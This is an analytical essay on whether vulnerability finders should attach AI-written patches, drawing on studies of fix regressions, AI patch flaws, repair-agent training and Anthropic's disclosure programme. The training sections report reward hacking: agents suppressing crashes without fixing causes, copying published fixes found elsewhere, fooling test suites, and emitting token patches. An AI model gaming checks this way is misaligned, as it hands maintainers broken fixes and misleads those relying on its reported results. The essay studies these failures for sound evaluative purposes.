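### How two deleted lines weakened Debian's keys

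Edge (2008), in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, traces the change to April 2006, when a Debian user ran OpenSSL under Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Valgrind warned that OpenSSL's random number generator was reading memory that the program hadn't yet written to. This is usually a mistake, but OpenSSL's developers did it on purpose, because the leftover contents might make the generator's output a little harder to predict.

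Kurt Roeckx, who maintained Debian's OpenSSL package, traced the problem to a line that appeared in two places. In one place, it mixed in the leftover memory, and removing it did no harm. In the other, it was in the function that added fresh randomness to the generator, and without it that function did nothing. A commenter on Financial Cryptography (2008) pointed out that the user's bug report covered only the harmless line. Roeckx had extended the fix to the other one because the code was the same.

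The change looked right because it silenced the warning and OpenSSL kept producing keys that seemed normal. It would probably have passed checks like those Google runs on its OSS-Fuzz patches.

Before making the change, Roeckx asked about it on an OpenSSL mailing list, suggesting the removal of both lines but admitting to having "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator). Few people replied, and one with an OpenSSL address was in favour if it helped with debugging. Ben Laurie, a core OpenSSL developer, later said that this was the wrong list and that Roeckx should have submitted a patch. Edge thinks OpenSSL would very probably never have released such a patch. Readers of Edge's article said that OpenSSL already had a build option for switching off the harmless line, so Debian hadn't needed to edit the code.

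Luciano Bello, another Debian developer, discovered that the generator was predictable, and Debian published a warning on 13 May 2008. Installing the corrected library didn't fix keys people had already made. So few keys were possible that Debian and Ubuntu could distribute a list of them, which let the remote login program SSH refuse anyone who used one.

In the debate about AI and coordinated disclosure, Lucas Holt argued that anyone who publishes a flaw should at least have their AI propose a patch instead of leaving the work to a stranger. In April 2026, Brian May replied in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that simple patches that look good can hide serious security issues, and gave the Debian change as an example.

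The warning is fair, although Roeckx was trying to clear an error reported by a tool, not to fix a vulnerability. But the case also supports sending patches to maintainers. OpenSSL's developers answered a casual question about two lines of code and never reviewed the change that Debian shipped. A candidate patch would at least have shown the actual edit to people who knew what the second line did.

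### How often people's fixes go wrong

The Debian case is only one example of how bad a small edit can be, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) cites an often-quoted estimate by Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, that roughly 7% of repairs introduce a new defect. Jones put the share above 20% for very complex and badly structured programs.

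Operating systems seem to be at the upper end of that range. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes for bugs that had reached users of Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. The figure was 39% for fixes for concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other.

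Developers who had never touched the relevant files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. To tell whether newcomers do worse, we would also need their share of the correct fixes. But Yin and colleagues also found that the people who wrote and reviewed bad fixes usually didn't know the code well enough. This is a concern for a patch requirement because the finder, who would write the first draft, is often new to the project.

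Those studies cover bugs of all kinds. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) is the largest study of security fixes. Li and Paxson collected 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects, then searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same vulnerability or the original fix. After they excluded cases where developers had finished all the changes within a day, 440 vulnerabilities (14.2%) remained.

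Li and Paxson read a random sample of 50 of these. In 26, the original fix was incomplete, and in 17 it had introduced a new error. Four had both problems. Applied to all the vulnerabilities, this gives:

| Problem with the original fix | Share of the sample | Estimated share of all security fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 26 of 50 (52%) | about 7% |
| Caused a regression | 17 of 50 (34%) | about 5% |
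| Either or both | 39 of 50 (78%) | about 11% |

With a sample of 50, the true regression rate could easily be between 3% and 7%. The method also misses any bad fix that nobody noticed, or that a developer corrected without mentioning the original, so Li and Paxson treat their figures as likely underestimates.

Incomplete fixes typically took half a year to correct, while regressions took about a month. This makes sense because users complain when a program stops working but usually can't see that a security hole is still open. Developers may then wrongly regard the software as safe (Woo, 2025).

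The P2PATCH study suggests that the number of unnoticed failures is large. Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote attacks to test the official fixes for 101 known flaws, and in 40 cases the fix left at least one gap. Developers have since closed 14 of the gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix. One gap was in plexus-utils, a Java library whose 2016 fix was meant to keep files extracted from an archive inside a chosen folder. The new check compared folder names as plain text, so it accepted some folders that it should have refused.

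The researchers could include only flaws they could reproduce, so 40 out of 101 isn't a rate for security fixes in general. Developers also haven't confirmed most of the gaps. But the result is so far above 7% that Li and Paxson's method, which relies on later corrections, probably misses many incomplete fixes.

People make much the same kinds of mistake as the AI systems in DARPA's contest. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, studied 26 faulty security fixes in the Linux kernel. They finished the work by August 2022, before coding agents were in use. Some developers treated the symptom of a crash instead of its cause. Others found the cause but missed the same mistake in similar code; one fix covered several file systems but left one out. Another developer cleared the wrong one of two similarly named variables,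 and the kernel kept leaking data for 1,564 days. Liu and colleagues looked only for failures, so their work doesn't show how often fixes fail.

### New security flaws in developers' and AI patches

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) directly compared patches written by people and by AI, looking for security flaws that the patches had added. They used SWE-bench, a large collection of bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, each with the change that developers made in response. They ran three code-scanning tools on each patch and kept a warning only if at least two tools flagged the same file. One researcher then checked the remaining warnings by hand.

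| Who wrote the patches | Issues in the set | New flaws | Issues affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 21,294 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 135 | 131 |
| Developers | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2,294 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 44 | 11 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |

On the full set, Llama 3.3 added about 11 times as many flaws as the developers did, but it still added them in only 0.6% of issues, compared with 0.06% for developers. On the smaller set, most of the counts are too low to support a ranking, and a difference of three to two could easily be chance.

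Three issues account for 35 of the 44 flaws that make OpenHands look much worse than the other agents. For one of those issues, it produced a change more than 500,000 lines long, which no maintainer would have merged. A more realistic danger is a patch that fixes the problem by bypassing the project's own protections. Django, a framework for building websites, was generating a faulty database query, and its developers corrected it with a small change. OpenHands instead wrote a replacement query by hand, which bypassed the code that normally keeps malicious input out of the database.

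For any given issue, none of the four agents added the same kind of flaw in the same file as the developers had. Reviewers therefore can't assume that an AI patch will go wrong where a person's patch would.

The results are fairly weak evidence of how well current agents repair vulnerabilities. Llama 3.3 is an old model, GPT-5.4 nano is a small one, and the four agents resolved only 22% to 34% of the issues. Most of the issues were unrelated to security. The flawed patches also tended to change more files than the other patches, whereas security fixes are usually small. In Li and Paxson's data, the median security fix changed 7 lines, compared with 16 for other bug fixes, and 70% of security fixes changed a single file.

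The filtering may also have favoured the developers. Sajadi and colleagues checked 60 warnings that only one tool had raised and found six pieces of insecure new code that the filtering had excluded, four in developers' patches and two in AI patches. The sample is too small to correct the totals, but it is a reason to treat the 11-fold difference as approximate.

### Why the human and AI rates aren't directly comparable

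The biggest problem with the SWE-bench comparison is that it compares developers' finished patches with AI models' first drafts. The developers' patches were the final versions that projects had merged, often after other people had reviewed and corrected them. Sajadi and colleagues deliberately tested the AI patches exactly as the models produced them, to keep the effect of human review out of the results.

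Review can greatly lower a failure rate. On PatchBench, 39 of every 100 Codex patches that stopped the crash were bad. If maintainers reviewed 100 such patches, accepted all 61 good ones and caught 90% of the bad ones, about 4 bad patches would get through, or 6% of those accepted. If they caught only half of the bad ones, the figure would be 24%. Reviewed Codex patches could therefore match the best or the worst human figures, depending on what share of the bad ones reviewers catch. Nobody has measured that share for either human or Codex patches on a comparable set of flaws.

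Regression rates also depend on how researchers look for failures. Most of the human figures count mistakes that someone happened to notice later, while benchmarks use tests designed to break each AI patch. For example, TechRadar's *Shock horror* reports that in an August 2026 study by 1Password, 20.1% of the AI patches fixed the flaw but changed how the application behaved, and another 4.5% added a new security problem. Together that is about five times Li and Paxson's 5% regression rate, but the AI patches had no human review and the researchers were looking for these specific faults.

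P2PATCH comes closer to a fair comparison, because Iranmanesh and colleagues ran the same attacks against the official fixes and the AI patches. The official fixes blocked 324 of the 390 attacks (83%). Single-pass patches from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, blocked about 257 (66%). Adding P2PATCH's attacking agent raised this to about 300 (77%).

The AI patches also stopped 27 of the 66 attacks that the developers' fixes had missed in a single pass, and 47 with the attacking agent. So people did better overall on this test, but by less than one would expect from the SWE-bench figures. The exact gap depends on which attacks the researchers thought of, and the test measures whether a fix is complete, not whether it breaks anything else.

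### The rsync release that broke backups

The fairest test of AI-written fixes is how they perform after a maintainer accepts them and users install them. The clearest public case is rsync, a widely used program for copying files and making backups. On 20 May 2026, its maintainer announced a security release that fixed six vulnerabilities (Tridgell 2026, in *rsync 3.4.3 released*).

Some users' incremental backups, which copy only what has changed since the last backup, then began to fail. Users searched the project's history and found changes that Claude had helped to write (Page, *Rsync 3.4.3 update breaks incremental backups, sparking debate over AI-generated code contributions*). People who got rsync through Ubuntu were also affected, because Ubuntu's security update fixed the vulnerabilities but introduced multiple regressions (*USN-8349-2*). Tridgell released a corrected version on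 8 June, 19 days after the first, and supplied patches for the older versions that distributions still used (Tridgell 2026, *rsync 3.4.4 released, regression fixes*).

It isn't clear that Claude caused the regressions. *Did Claude increase bugs in rsync?* (2026) calls the connection spurious and traces the outrage to a social media post whose author had noticed only that the faulty release contained Claude's changes. The rsync project (2026) partly blames its test suite, which didn't cover enough of what users do with the program. Those tests could miss a person's mistake just as easily.

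The project's earlier security fixes had caused regressions too. In August 2022, before AI coding agents existed, a fix for one vulnerability broke ordinary transfers. One user wrote in Arch Linux's *[rsync] Latest CVE-2022-29154 patch seems to cause other bugs* (2022) that all five of their nightly backups had hung for hours. The security fixes in version 3.4.0 also caused regressions, which a follow-up release fixed in January 2025. According to rsync's release notes, the researchers who found those flaws, most of them at Google, had worked with the project to develop and test the fixes. Regressions occurred even with the kind of expert help that a patch requirement is meant to secure.

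Rsync had trouble after security fixes in 2022, 2025 and 2026, so there is little reason to single out the release that Claude helped with. But that release does show that AI-assisted security work can get past an experienced maintainer and reach users with serious faults.

The project has since become stricter about testing. Version 3.5.0 fixed 33 security issues. According to the project's notes, which FreeBSD reproduces, every fix comes with a test that fails on the old code. Such a test wouldn't necessarily catch a patch that breaks backups. Catching that requires tests of the features people use every day.

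## Training agents to repair and checking their patches

The rsync regressions reached users partly because the project's tests didn't cover what broke. A weak test can do more damage when developers use it to train an agent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the program gives a high score to any patch that stops a crash, the model may learn to stop crashes without repairing their causes. Developers who train agents to repair flaws and maintainers who check patches therefore both need tests that can distinguish good patches from bad ones.

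### What developers have rewarded

Running a patch is the obvious way to score it, but many public collections of flaws contain only the code before and after the fix, not everything needed to build the program. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of training methods, recommends scoring a patch by its similarity to the known fix when it can't be run.

In *SeCuRepair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model this way. A patch scored zero if it wasn't valid code. Otherwise its score was the average of its similarity to the developers' fix in wording, grammatical structure, data flow and the order in which the program's steps can run. On a 100-point scale of code similarity, this training raised the model's results from 29.6 to 36.1 on one set of flaws and from 25.9 to 31.3 on another. Neither set included projects from the training data.

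Four experts then rated 309 of the model's patches by how closely their meaning matched the developers' fixes. They considered 58% workable drafts, compared with 50% for GPT-4o, but gave only 10% the top rating. Nobody ran the patches, which is a serious weakness for security work because changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" can fix a flaw or create one, and two patches that differ only in this way would score almost the same on all four measures.

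In *Vul-R2*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2025) added a second AI model to judge whether each new patch solved the same problem as the developers' fix, which it was shown. The model being trained lost 2 points if the judge rejected its patch. If the judge accepted the patch, the model earned 1 point, plus up to 1 more for similarity. The trained model repaired 49 more flaws than the best competing system, counting only patches that exactly matched the developers' fix. A patch that just suppresses the crash can't pass that test unless the developers' fix did the same, but the test also fails correct patches that are written differently. Yang and colleagues decided against using an AI judge because models often can't distinguish a vulnerable function from its repaired version.

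In *Reinforcement Building*, Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026) did run the patches. They trained two open Gemma models, rewarding each patch that built and stopped the proof of concept from working. They also tried improving the harness (the instructions, tools and limits around a model) without changing the models. Claude Opus 5.5 read the logs of successful and failed attempts and proposed changes to the harness, and the researchers' system kept a change only if it helped on other flaws.

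The table shows the share of flaws that each version repaired on SEC-bench, on PatchBench and on a third benchmark, CyberGym-E2E:

| Model and method | SEC-bench | CyberGym-E2E | PatchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, basic harness | 45.5% | 40.2% | 5.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 53.7% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, improved harness | 77.7% | 70.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, basic harness | 4.8% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
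| Gemma-4-E4B, reinforcement learning | 4.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, improved harness | 40.8% | 17.1% | 10.4% |

The larger model's reinforcement learning results come from 384 training attempts. With 1,408, reinforcement learning matched the improved harness on SEC-bench. The smaller model made no significant gains even after 3,584 attempts, because it almost never succeeded and so had almost no rewards to learn from. Improving the harness still helped this model, since the log of a failed attempt can show what went wrong.

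### Did the models learn to pass without fixing the cause?

The PatchBench results suggest that the larger model learned to do more than stop crashes. Its training rewarded any patch that built and stopped the crash. PatchBench is designed to catch patches that only stop the crash, and the model solved about three of its 53 tasks before training and nine afterward.

Lbath and colleagues used a stricter test when improving the harness: a patch also had to stop variants of the proof of concept, and the patched program had to leak no memory and run the project's sample inputs without errors. The improved harness beat reinforcement learning by 20 points on SEC-bench, but by only 1.5 points on PatchBench, which is less than one task. Some of the SEC-bench lead may therefore have come from crash suppression. But the vulnerabilities in PatchBench are also harder to repair, which could explain the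 smaller lead there, and we can't distinguish between the two explanations from the scores alone.

Evidence that agents earn rewards without doing the work is clearer in general programming. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model of that name, describes agents that were supposed to repair a project using a bug report and a copy of its code. Some found the published fix elsewhere and based their patch on it. Such a patch might work, so testing it wouldn't reveal the shortcut, but what the agent learned may be of little use on a newly found flaw that has no published fix.

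Tests can also accept patches that are wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports deliberate attempts to fool the tests in several sets of programming tasks. The attempts succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in one set and 9 of 112 in another. A review of 1,344 passing solutions from agents on the second set's public leaderboard found only 12 that were wrong. But training could make wrong solutions more common, because it rewards any solution that passes.

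Adding more tests isn't an easy solution. In the same audit, 61.9% of the tests that AI models wrote to close the gaps rejected the correct patch. Training on those tests would teach a model to avoid correct patches.

Some developers also reward small patches. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) describes AdaPatcher, a system trained to prefer patches that change less code. Small patches are easier to review, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that making patches smaller didn't stop some of them from passing the tests used during repair but failing independent ones.

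### The two-sided test

A proof of concept can fail on a patched program for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as a missing file on the test machine. The two-sided test guards against mistaking such a failure for a fix by requiring that the flaw appear before the patch, disappear after it, and return when the tester removes the patch.

*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at IBM Research that uses this test. The system learns patterns from past security fixes, searches other programs for the same mistakes, tries to trigger what it finds and writes patches. In results from September 2026, it produced patches for 23 findings, and all 23 passed.

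This result is much weaker than a 100% success rate suggests. Only 11 of the findings came from an independent project, OpenAI's Python library, and the other 12 came from two exercises. The study's table of large-scale scans lists no finding in the OpenAI library with evidence from running the code, which is hard to reconcile with 11 working proofs of concept. The agent transcribed its own test output, and the researchers didn't rerun the tests. Wu and colleagues warn that the sample "does not measure general patch correctness or maintainer acceptance".

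Even a carefully run two-sided test proves only that the patch stops the proof of concept from working. If the proof of concept is a large malformed image, a patch that made the image library refuse all large pictures would pass, because the library would reject the image with the patch and crash without it.

Wu and colleagues say that the test also prevents a broken build from counting as a fix. This is true only if the build stays broken after the tester removes the patch. If the patch itself broke the build, removing it would repair the build and bring back the flaw, as the test requires. Testers therefore have to check separately that the patched program builds and runs.

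### DeepDiff and changes in behaviour

PatchBench catches regressions by comparing each patch with a correct one, but nobody has a correct patch for a newly found flaw. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, October 2026) instead compares the patched program with the vulnerable original. A good patch should change how the program handles inputs that trigger the flaw and usually nothing else.

One of Sarker and Lahiri's examples comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The program turned a name into a number and used that number as a position in a list, without checking that the list was long enough. The developers added the missing check. Sarker and Lahiri also tested a bad patch that accidentally reversed another condition, so the program rejected every valid name. This patch built successfully, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests.

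DeepDiff can catch this mistake by trying a valid name, because the vulnerable program creates a file and the patched one does not. More generally, DeepDiff runs both versions on inputs that don't crash the original, records the values each version stores while running the affected function, and reports any input for which the records differ. A maintainer can then run that input and see what changed. In another version of the method, Claude Opus 4.6 only reads the code and predicts which inputs the two programs would handle differently.

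Sarker and Lahiri tested DeepDiff on 134 good patches and 251 bad ones, all of which stopped the original crash. They made the bad patches by altering developers' fixes, for example by reversing a condition or moving a limit by one.

| Method | Bad patches caught | Good patches wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Compare runs on simple variations of the crashing input | 10% | 6% |
| Compare runs on inputs suggested by the AI model's analysis of the patch | 64% | 18% |
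| The same, but require a clear visible difference | 62% | 13% |
| AI model reads the code without running it | 79% | 19% |
| The same, but require at least 12 predicted differences | 16% | 0% |

Running the AI-suggested inputs and checking only for crashes or failed builds caught 6% of the bad patches, while DeepDiff caught 64% by comparing the two versions' behaviour. The choice of inputs mattered about as much as how the results were checked. The strictest setting never flagged a good patch, but it missed 84% of the bad ones.

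Many of the false alarms occurred because developers had deliberately changed the program's behaviour. In another OpenSC flaw, the original code sometimes carried on after an error without crashing. The developers' fix made it stop and report the error, so DeepDiff flagged the fix. DeepDiff would probably also flag the correct patch for the mruby flaw, because that patch changes the program's results on some harmless inputs. An alarm therefore justifies reviewing a patch but not rejecting it automatically.

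DeepDiff can also fail to catch a patch that blocks one route to a flaw but leaves another open, because the program may behave normally on every harmless input. The attacks that Iranmanesh and colleagues ran against patched programs are better suited to finding a remaining route, but they can't show that none exists.

DeepDiff would help a maintainer, but not enough to accept patches without review. If 39 of 100 patches that stop a crash are bad, as with Codex on PatchBench, a tool that catches 64% of bad patches and wrongly flags 18% of good ones would flag 25 bad patches and 11 good ones. Of the 64 patches left, 14 (22%) would still be bad. Real AI mistakes could also be harder to catch than the artificial ones in this study.

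### What an outsider can verify

The easiest thing to verify is that a patch exists, because the finder can send it. A finder who wants to keep the patch secret for now can instead publish a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), like those in Anthropic's disclosure programme. The hash can later prove that the patch existed when the hash was published, but neither method shows that the patch works.

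Checking that the finder tested the patch is harder but often possible. An outsider with the patch, the proof of concept and a working build can repeat the test. The finder's own record is weaker evidence, even when it is accurate. In one of Lbath and colleagues' runs, the smaller Gemma model was repairing GPAC, a program for handling media files. It edited the code and ran the proof of concept four times but never rebuilt the program, so it tested the old version each time. An accurate log would still list four tests.

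Agents may also misread or invent the output of the tools they run, which *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists as a known but little-studied problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* recommends keeping the logs and each test's name and result, so that nobody mistakes a skipped test for a passed one. It also describes an early experiment in which a patched version of PHP helped evaluate its own test results. Detailed records are useful, but rerunning the tests independently gives much stronger evidence.

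A serious attempt that produced no patch is the hardest thing to verify. The two-sided test and DeepDiff both need a patch to examine, so an outsider has to rely on the finder's account and on logs that the finder could have edited or selected.

The length of a log is a poor measure of effort. With the basic harness, 45% of the larger Gemma model's runs reached a limit before it submitted a patch, mostly because it was repeating itself. In one run, it printed the same pieces of code 133 times in a row and never edited a file. Judged by the number of commands, that attempt would have seemed thorough. A careful reader of the log would notice the repetition, but reading it would take the time that a patch requirement is meant to save.

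Repeating a failed repair attempt wouldn't show whether the first was half-hearted either, because the same agent can fail once and succeed the next time. Wu and colleagues ran their system ten times on the same version of Pillow, an image library, using the same model. The runs reported 243 suspected flaws in total, but only 56 appeared in all ten. Those runs searched for flaws rather than repairing them, but repair attempts probably vary too.

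It also isn't obvious what should count as a serious attempt. The smaller Gemma model repaired 4.8% of the SEC-bench flaws with the basic harness and 40.8% with the improved one. Building the improved harness cost about $27 in calls to Claude, plus the cost of running the small model. An operator who used the basic harness may have tried in good faith and still had little chance of success. A rule could require better tools, but someone would have to decide which are good enough and update that decision as models improve.

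### Why counting patches invites token ones

A rule requiring a patch with every report is easier to enforce than one requiring only an attempt, which outsiders can't easily verify. But requiring a patch encourages finders to send token patches that don't repair the flaw. *PatchIsland* (2026) gives the example of stopping a crash by removing a critical function.

Training can lead an agent to produce token patches even if it has no intent to deceive. After reinforcement learning, the smaller Gemma model ended 22% of its runs without a patch, down from 32%. But most of the additional patches didn't build, and the model repaired no more flaws than before. It would still have scored better under a rule that counted patches.

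Lbath and colleagues also tested ContraFix, a repair system that withholds patches it can't verify. With the same small model, it produced no patch in half of its runs but repaired 33.5% of the flaws, compared with 4.8% for the basic harness. A maintainer would be much better off with ContraFix, but a rule that required a patch every time would penalise it for withholding unverified patches.

Curl's bug bounty shows how strongly incentives can affect what people submit. According to Ding and colleagues, about 20% of its reports were low-quality AI output by mid-2025, and only around 5% of all reports were valid. Stenberg ended the bounty to remove the incentive for poor reports. A patch requirement wouldn't pay anyone, but if maintainers read only reports that include a patch, finders will have a reason to attach one even if it is bad.

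Penalties for bad patches might discourage this, but they would have to be larger than the one in DARPA's contest, where the accuracy multiplier barely reduced the score for a single failure. Someone would also have to identify the bad patches, which the usual checks often miss.

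## Anthropic's disclosure programme, where a patch is sent if one exists

Anthropic does not require a patch before it reports a flaw, but it sends a candidate patch if it has one. By November 2026 it had reported more than 5,000 flaws in open-source software. The published figures are less useful than one would hope for judging whether voluntary patches get flaws repaired sooner, though that many reports should be enough to show it.

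### What Anthropic promises

Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company aims to tell maintainers about a flaw as soon as possible. A human security researcher generally reviews and confirms each finding first, and Anthropic labels the ones that came from AI. If Anthropic has the source code and its tools produce a candidate patch, it includes the patch, labels its origin and offers to work with the maintainer on a finished fix. It also tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending many findings.

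Anthropic's promise about patches doesn't commit it to attempting one for every flaw, testing patches to any stated standard, or telling the maintainer when an attempt has failed.

Closed software is the clearest case where the finder may have no patch to send, because the vendor keeps the source code private and gives customers only the finished program. An outsider can sometimes find a flaw in that program, but can't write and test a change to source code they have never seen. Anthropic's policy covers closed software only where Anthropic has authorisation to do the research, and even then it may not have the source. A patch requirement would need to exempt such cases or accept a substitute, such as an explanation of the cause or a setting that switches off the faulty feature. An exemption would probably do little harm, because vendors of closed software usually employ engineers who know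 the code.

Some flaws are in a specification that many programs follow, such as an internet protocol. Patching one program could stop it from communicating with the others, so here too a finder may be unable to supply a useful fix alone.

The promise of human review also has exceptions. Of the 5,087 reports that maintainers had received by 2 November, 3,225 (63%) came directly from Anthropic without an independent check by an outside security firm. Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, so sending them didn't necessarily break the promise.

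### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic tracks the programme on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the figures for 22 May to a security mailing list. The dashboard from Anthropic (2026) has since moved on to 2 November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
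| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The dashboard text describes the reported flaws as "disclosed". Coopersmith pointed out that this means reported to maintainers, not made public.

By November, six outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real. Some of those 6,009 may not have needed a patch, because they include bugs that somebody else had already reported and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach. The programme gives priority to serious findings, so the share of real bugs may be different among the 31,590 candidates the firms hadn't reviewed.

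The share of reports with a released patch doubled between the two dates, although the number of reports more than tripled. Both shares make maintainers look slower than they are, because a report counts from the day Anthropic sends it, while a patch counts only once it is released. Suppose a finder sends 100 reports on the first of each month, starting in January, and maintainers fix every one exactly three months later. At the end of June, maintainers have fixed 300 of the 600 reports, or 50%, though they have neglected none. If the finder had sent 200 reports in June, the share would be 43%.

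But recent reports can't explain the whole shortfall. By 2 November, every report in the May total was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 reports, 967 of them (61%) would still have had no patch that Anthropic knew about.

The true number of unrepaired flaws from that group is probably lower. Anthropic has since stopped counting many reports that duplicated its other findings, and some of those duplicates may date from before May. It also misses some fixes that projects release without an advisory. About 70% of the May reports went out unvetted, so some may have been false alarms. Still, the number of reports without a known patch grew from 1,499 in May to 4,458 in November, and corrections of this kind seem unlikely to reverse that trend.

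In May, Anthropic acknowledged in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem". The post is an update on its effort to have about 50 partners search important software with Claude Mythos Preview. Several maintainers had told the company that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A candidate patch is supposed to shorten that step, so many of these reports may have come without a patch, or with one that the maintainers couldn't use.

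Anthropic doesn't publish how many reports included a candidate patch or how many of those patches maintainers adopted. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a flaw counts as patched once a patch has landed after the report, whoever wrote it. Either Claude or the maintainers could therefore have written most of the patches for the 629 patched flaws, and the count doesn't show whether sending patches speeds up repair.

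Even with those numbers, a simple comparison would be misleading. The flaws for which Claude produces a patch are probably easier to fix than the others, so maintainers might repair them sooner even if they never opened the patch. A fair test would have to compare flaws that are about equally hard to fix.

Davi Ottenheimer, a critic of the programme, asked in flyingpenguin's *Mythos Grading Mythos* why Anthropic doesn't generate a patch and attach it to the report. Ottenheimer contrasted the 75 serious open-source flaws that had patches in May with the 2,100 flaws that Anthropic's business customers had patched with Claude Opus 4.7 in three weeks. Anthropic attributes most of that difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. This convincingly explains the difference in speed, but it doesn't explain why any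 open-source report would arrive without a draft patch.

Ottenheimer also argues, less convincingly, that a model locates a flaw by already knowing the fix, so Anthropic must be withholding fixes it has. But on PatchBench, all 11 agents were given the proof of concept and still failed to repair almost a third of the flaws. Ottenheimer offers no direct evidence of withholding, and Anthropic's policy commits it to sending the patches its tools produce. However, outsiders can't check how often it does so without a count of attached patches.

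### What Mozilla did with Claude's patches

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox's code. After twenty minutes, Claude reported a memory error in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the bug. They then sent a description of it to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, along with a proposed patch to help Mozilla work out the root cause. Claude had written the patch and the team had validated it.

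While the researchers were preparing that report, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla got in touch and, after seeing a few more validated bugs, encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each crash first, including crashes that might not affect security.

Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports. Over two weeks it found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla fixed most of the reported issues in Firefox 148.

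Mozilla's engineers said three things helped them trust the reports: small test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches. Ben Asher and colleagues mention in a footnote that Mozilla patched the vulnerabilities independently, so the candidate patches apparently helped by explaining what was wrong. This fits the view of Aniszczyk and colleagues that a draft patch can save time even when the maintainer merges a different fix. But this is one case, reported by the company whose model wrote the patches, and nobody measured the time saved.

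Mozilla's request for bulk reports is a problem for a strict patch requirement, because Mozilla wanted crashes that nobody had confirmed as security flaws. A rule that each report must include a tested patch would have held those reports back. Mozilla is unusual in having enough engineers to sort through so many reports. A two-person project that received 112 reports might well have joined the maintainers asking Anthropic to slow down. Because reports that help one project can overwhelm another, there is some reason to let projects choose what finders send them.

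Mozilla soon began searching its own code, and by May it had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. When maintainers run the agent themselves, there is no outside report to attach a patch to, and the first people to see a flaw can also fix it.

Ben Asher and colleagues check Claude's patches by using a tool to try to trigger the original bug again and running the project's test suite to catch regressions. They describe passing both checks as the minimum for a plausible patch and recommend that maintainers review it as closely as any outsider's code. This advice is sensible because many bad patches passed similar checks in PatchBench and DARPA's contest.

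### Would attempting a patch first delay the warning?

Maintainers will soon have much less time to respond. New deadlines apply to reports that Anthropic sends from 1 January 2027:

| Deadline | Earlier reports | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of high- and critical-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Publication of flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
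| Referral to an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic explains in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that the old norms were based on fixes being made at human speed and two finders being unlikely to discover the same bug. Models can now help write fixes, and Anthropic sees duplicate discoveries more often. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, or 7 more if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws in a specification.

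The main objection to attempting a patch first is that it delays the warning to the maintainer, and that delay is more dangerous the more often others find the same flaws. The 30-day deadline runs from the report, so a slow attempt wouldn't reduce the maintainer's time to respond, but it would lengthen the period when only the finder and perhaps an attacker know about the flaw. With a ten-day attempt, a serious flaw would reach its deadline 40 days after discovery instead of 30. For a flaw attackers were already using, the attempt alone would take longer than the whole period Anthropic normally allows before publication.

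An attempt at a patch needn't take ten days. The systems in DARPA's contest took 45 minutes on average to submit one, and even a few hours would matter little compared with 30 days.

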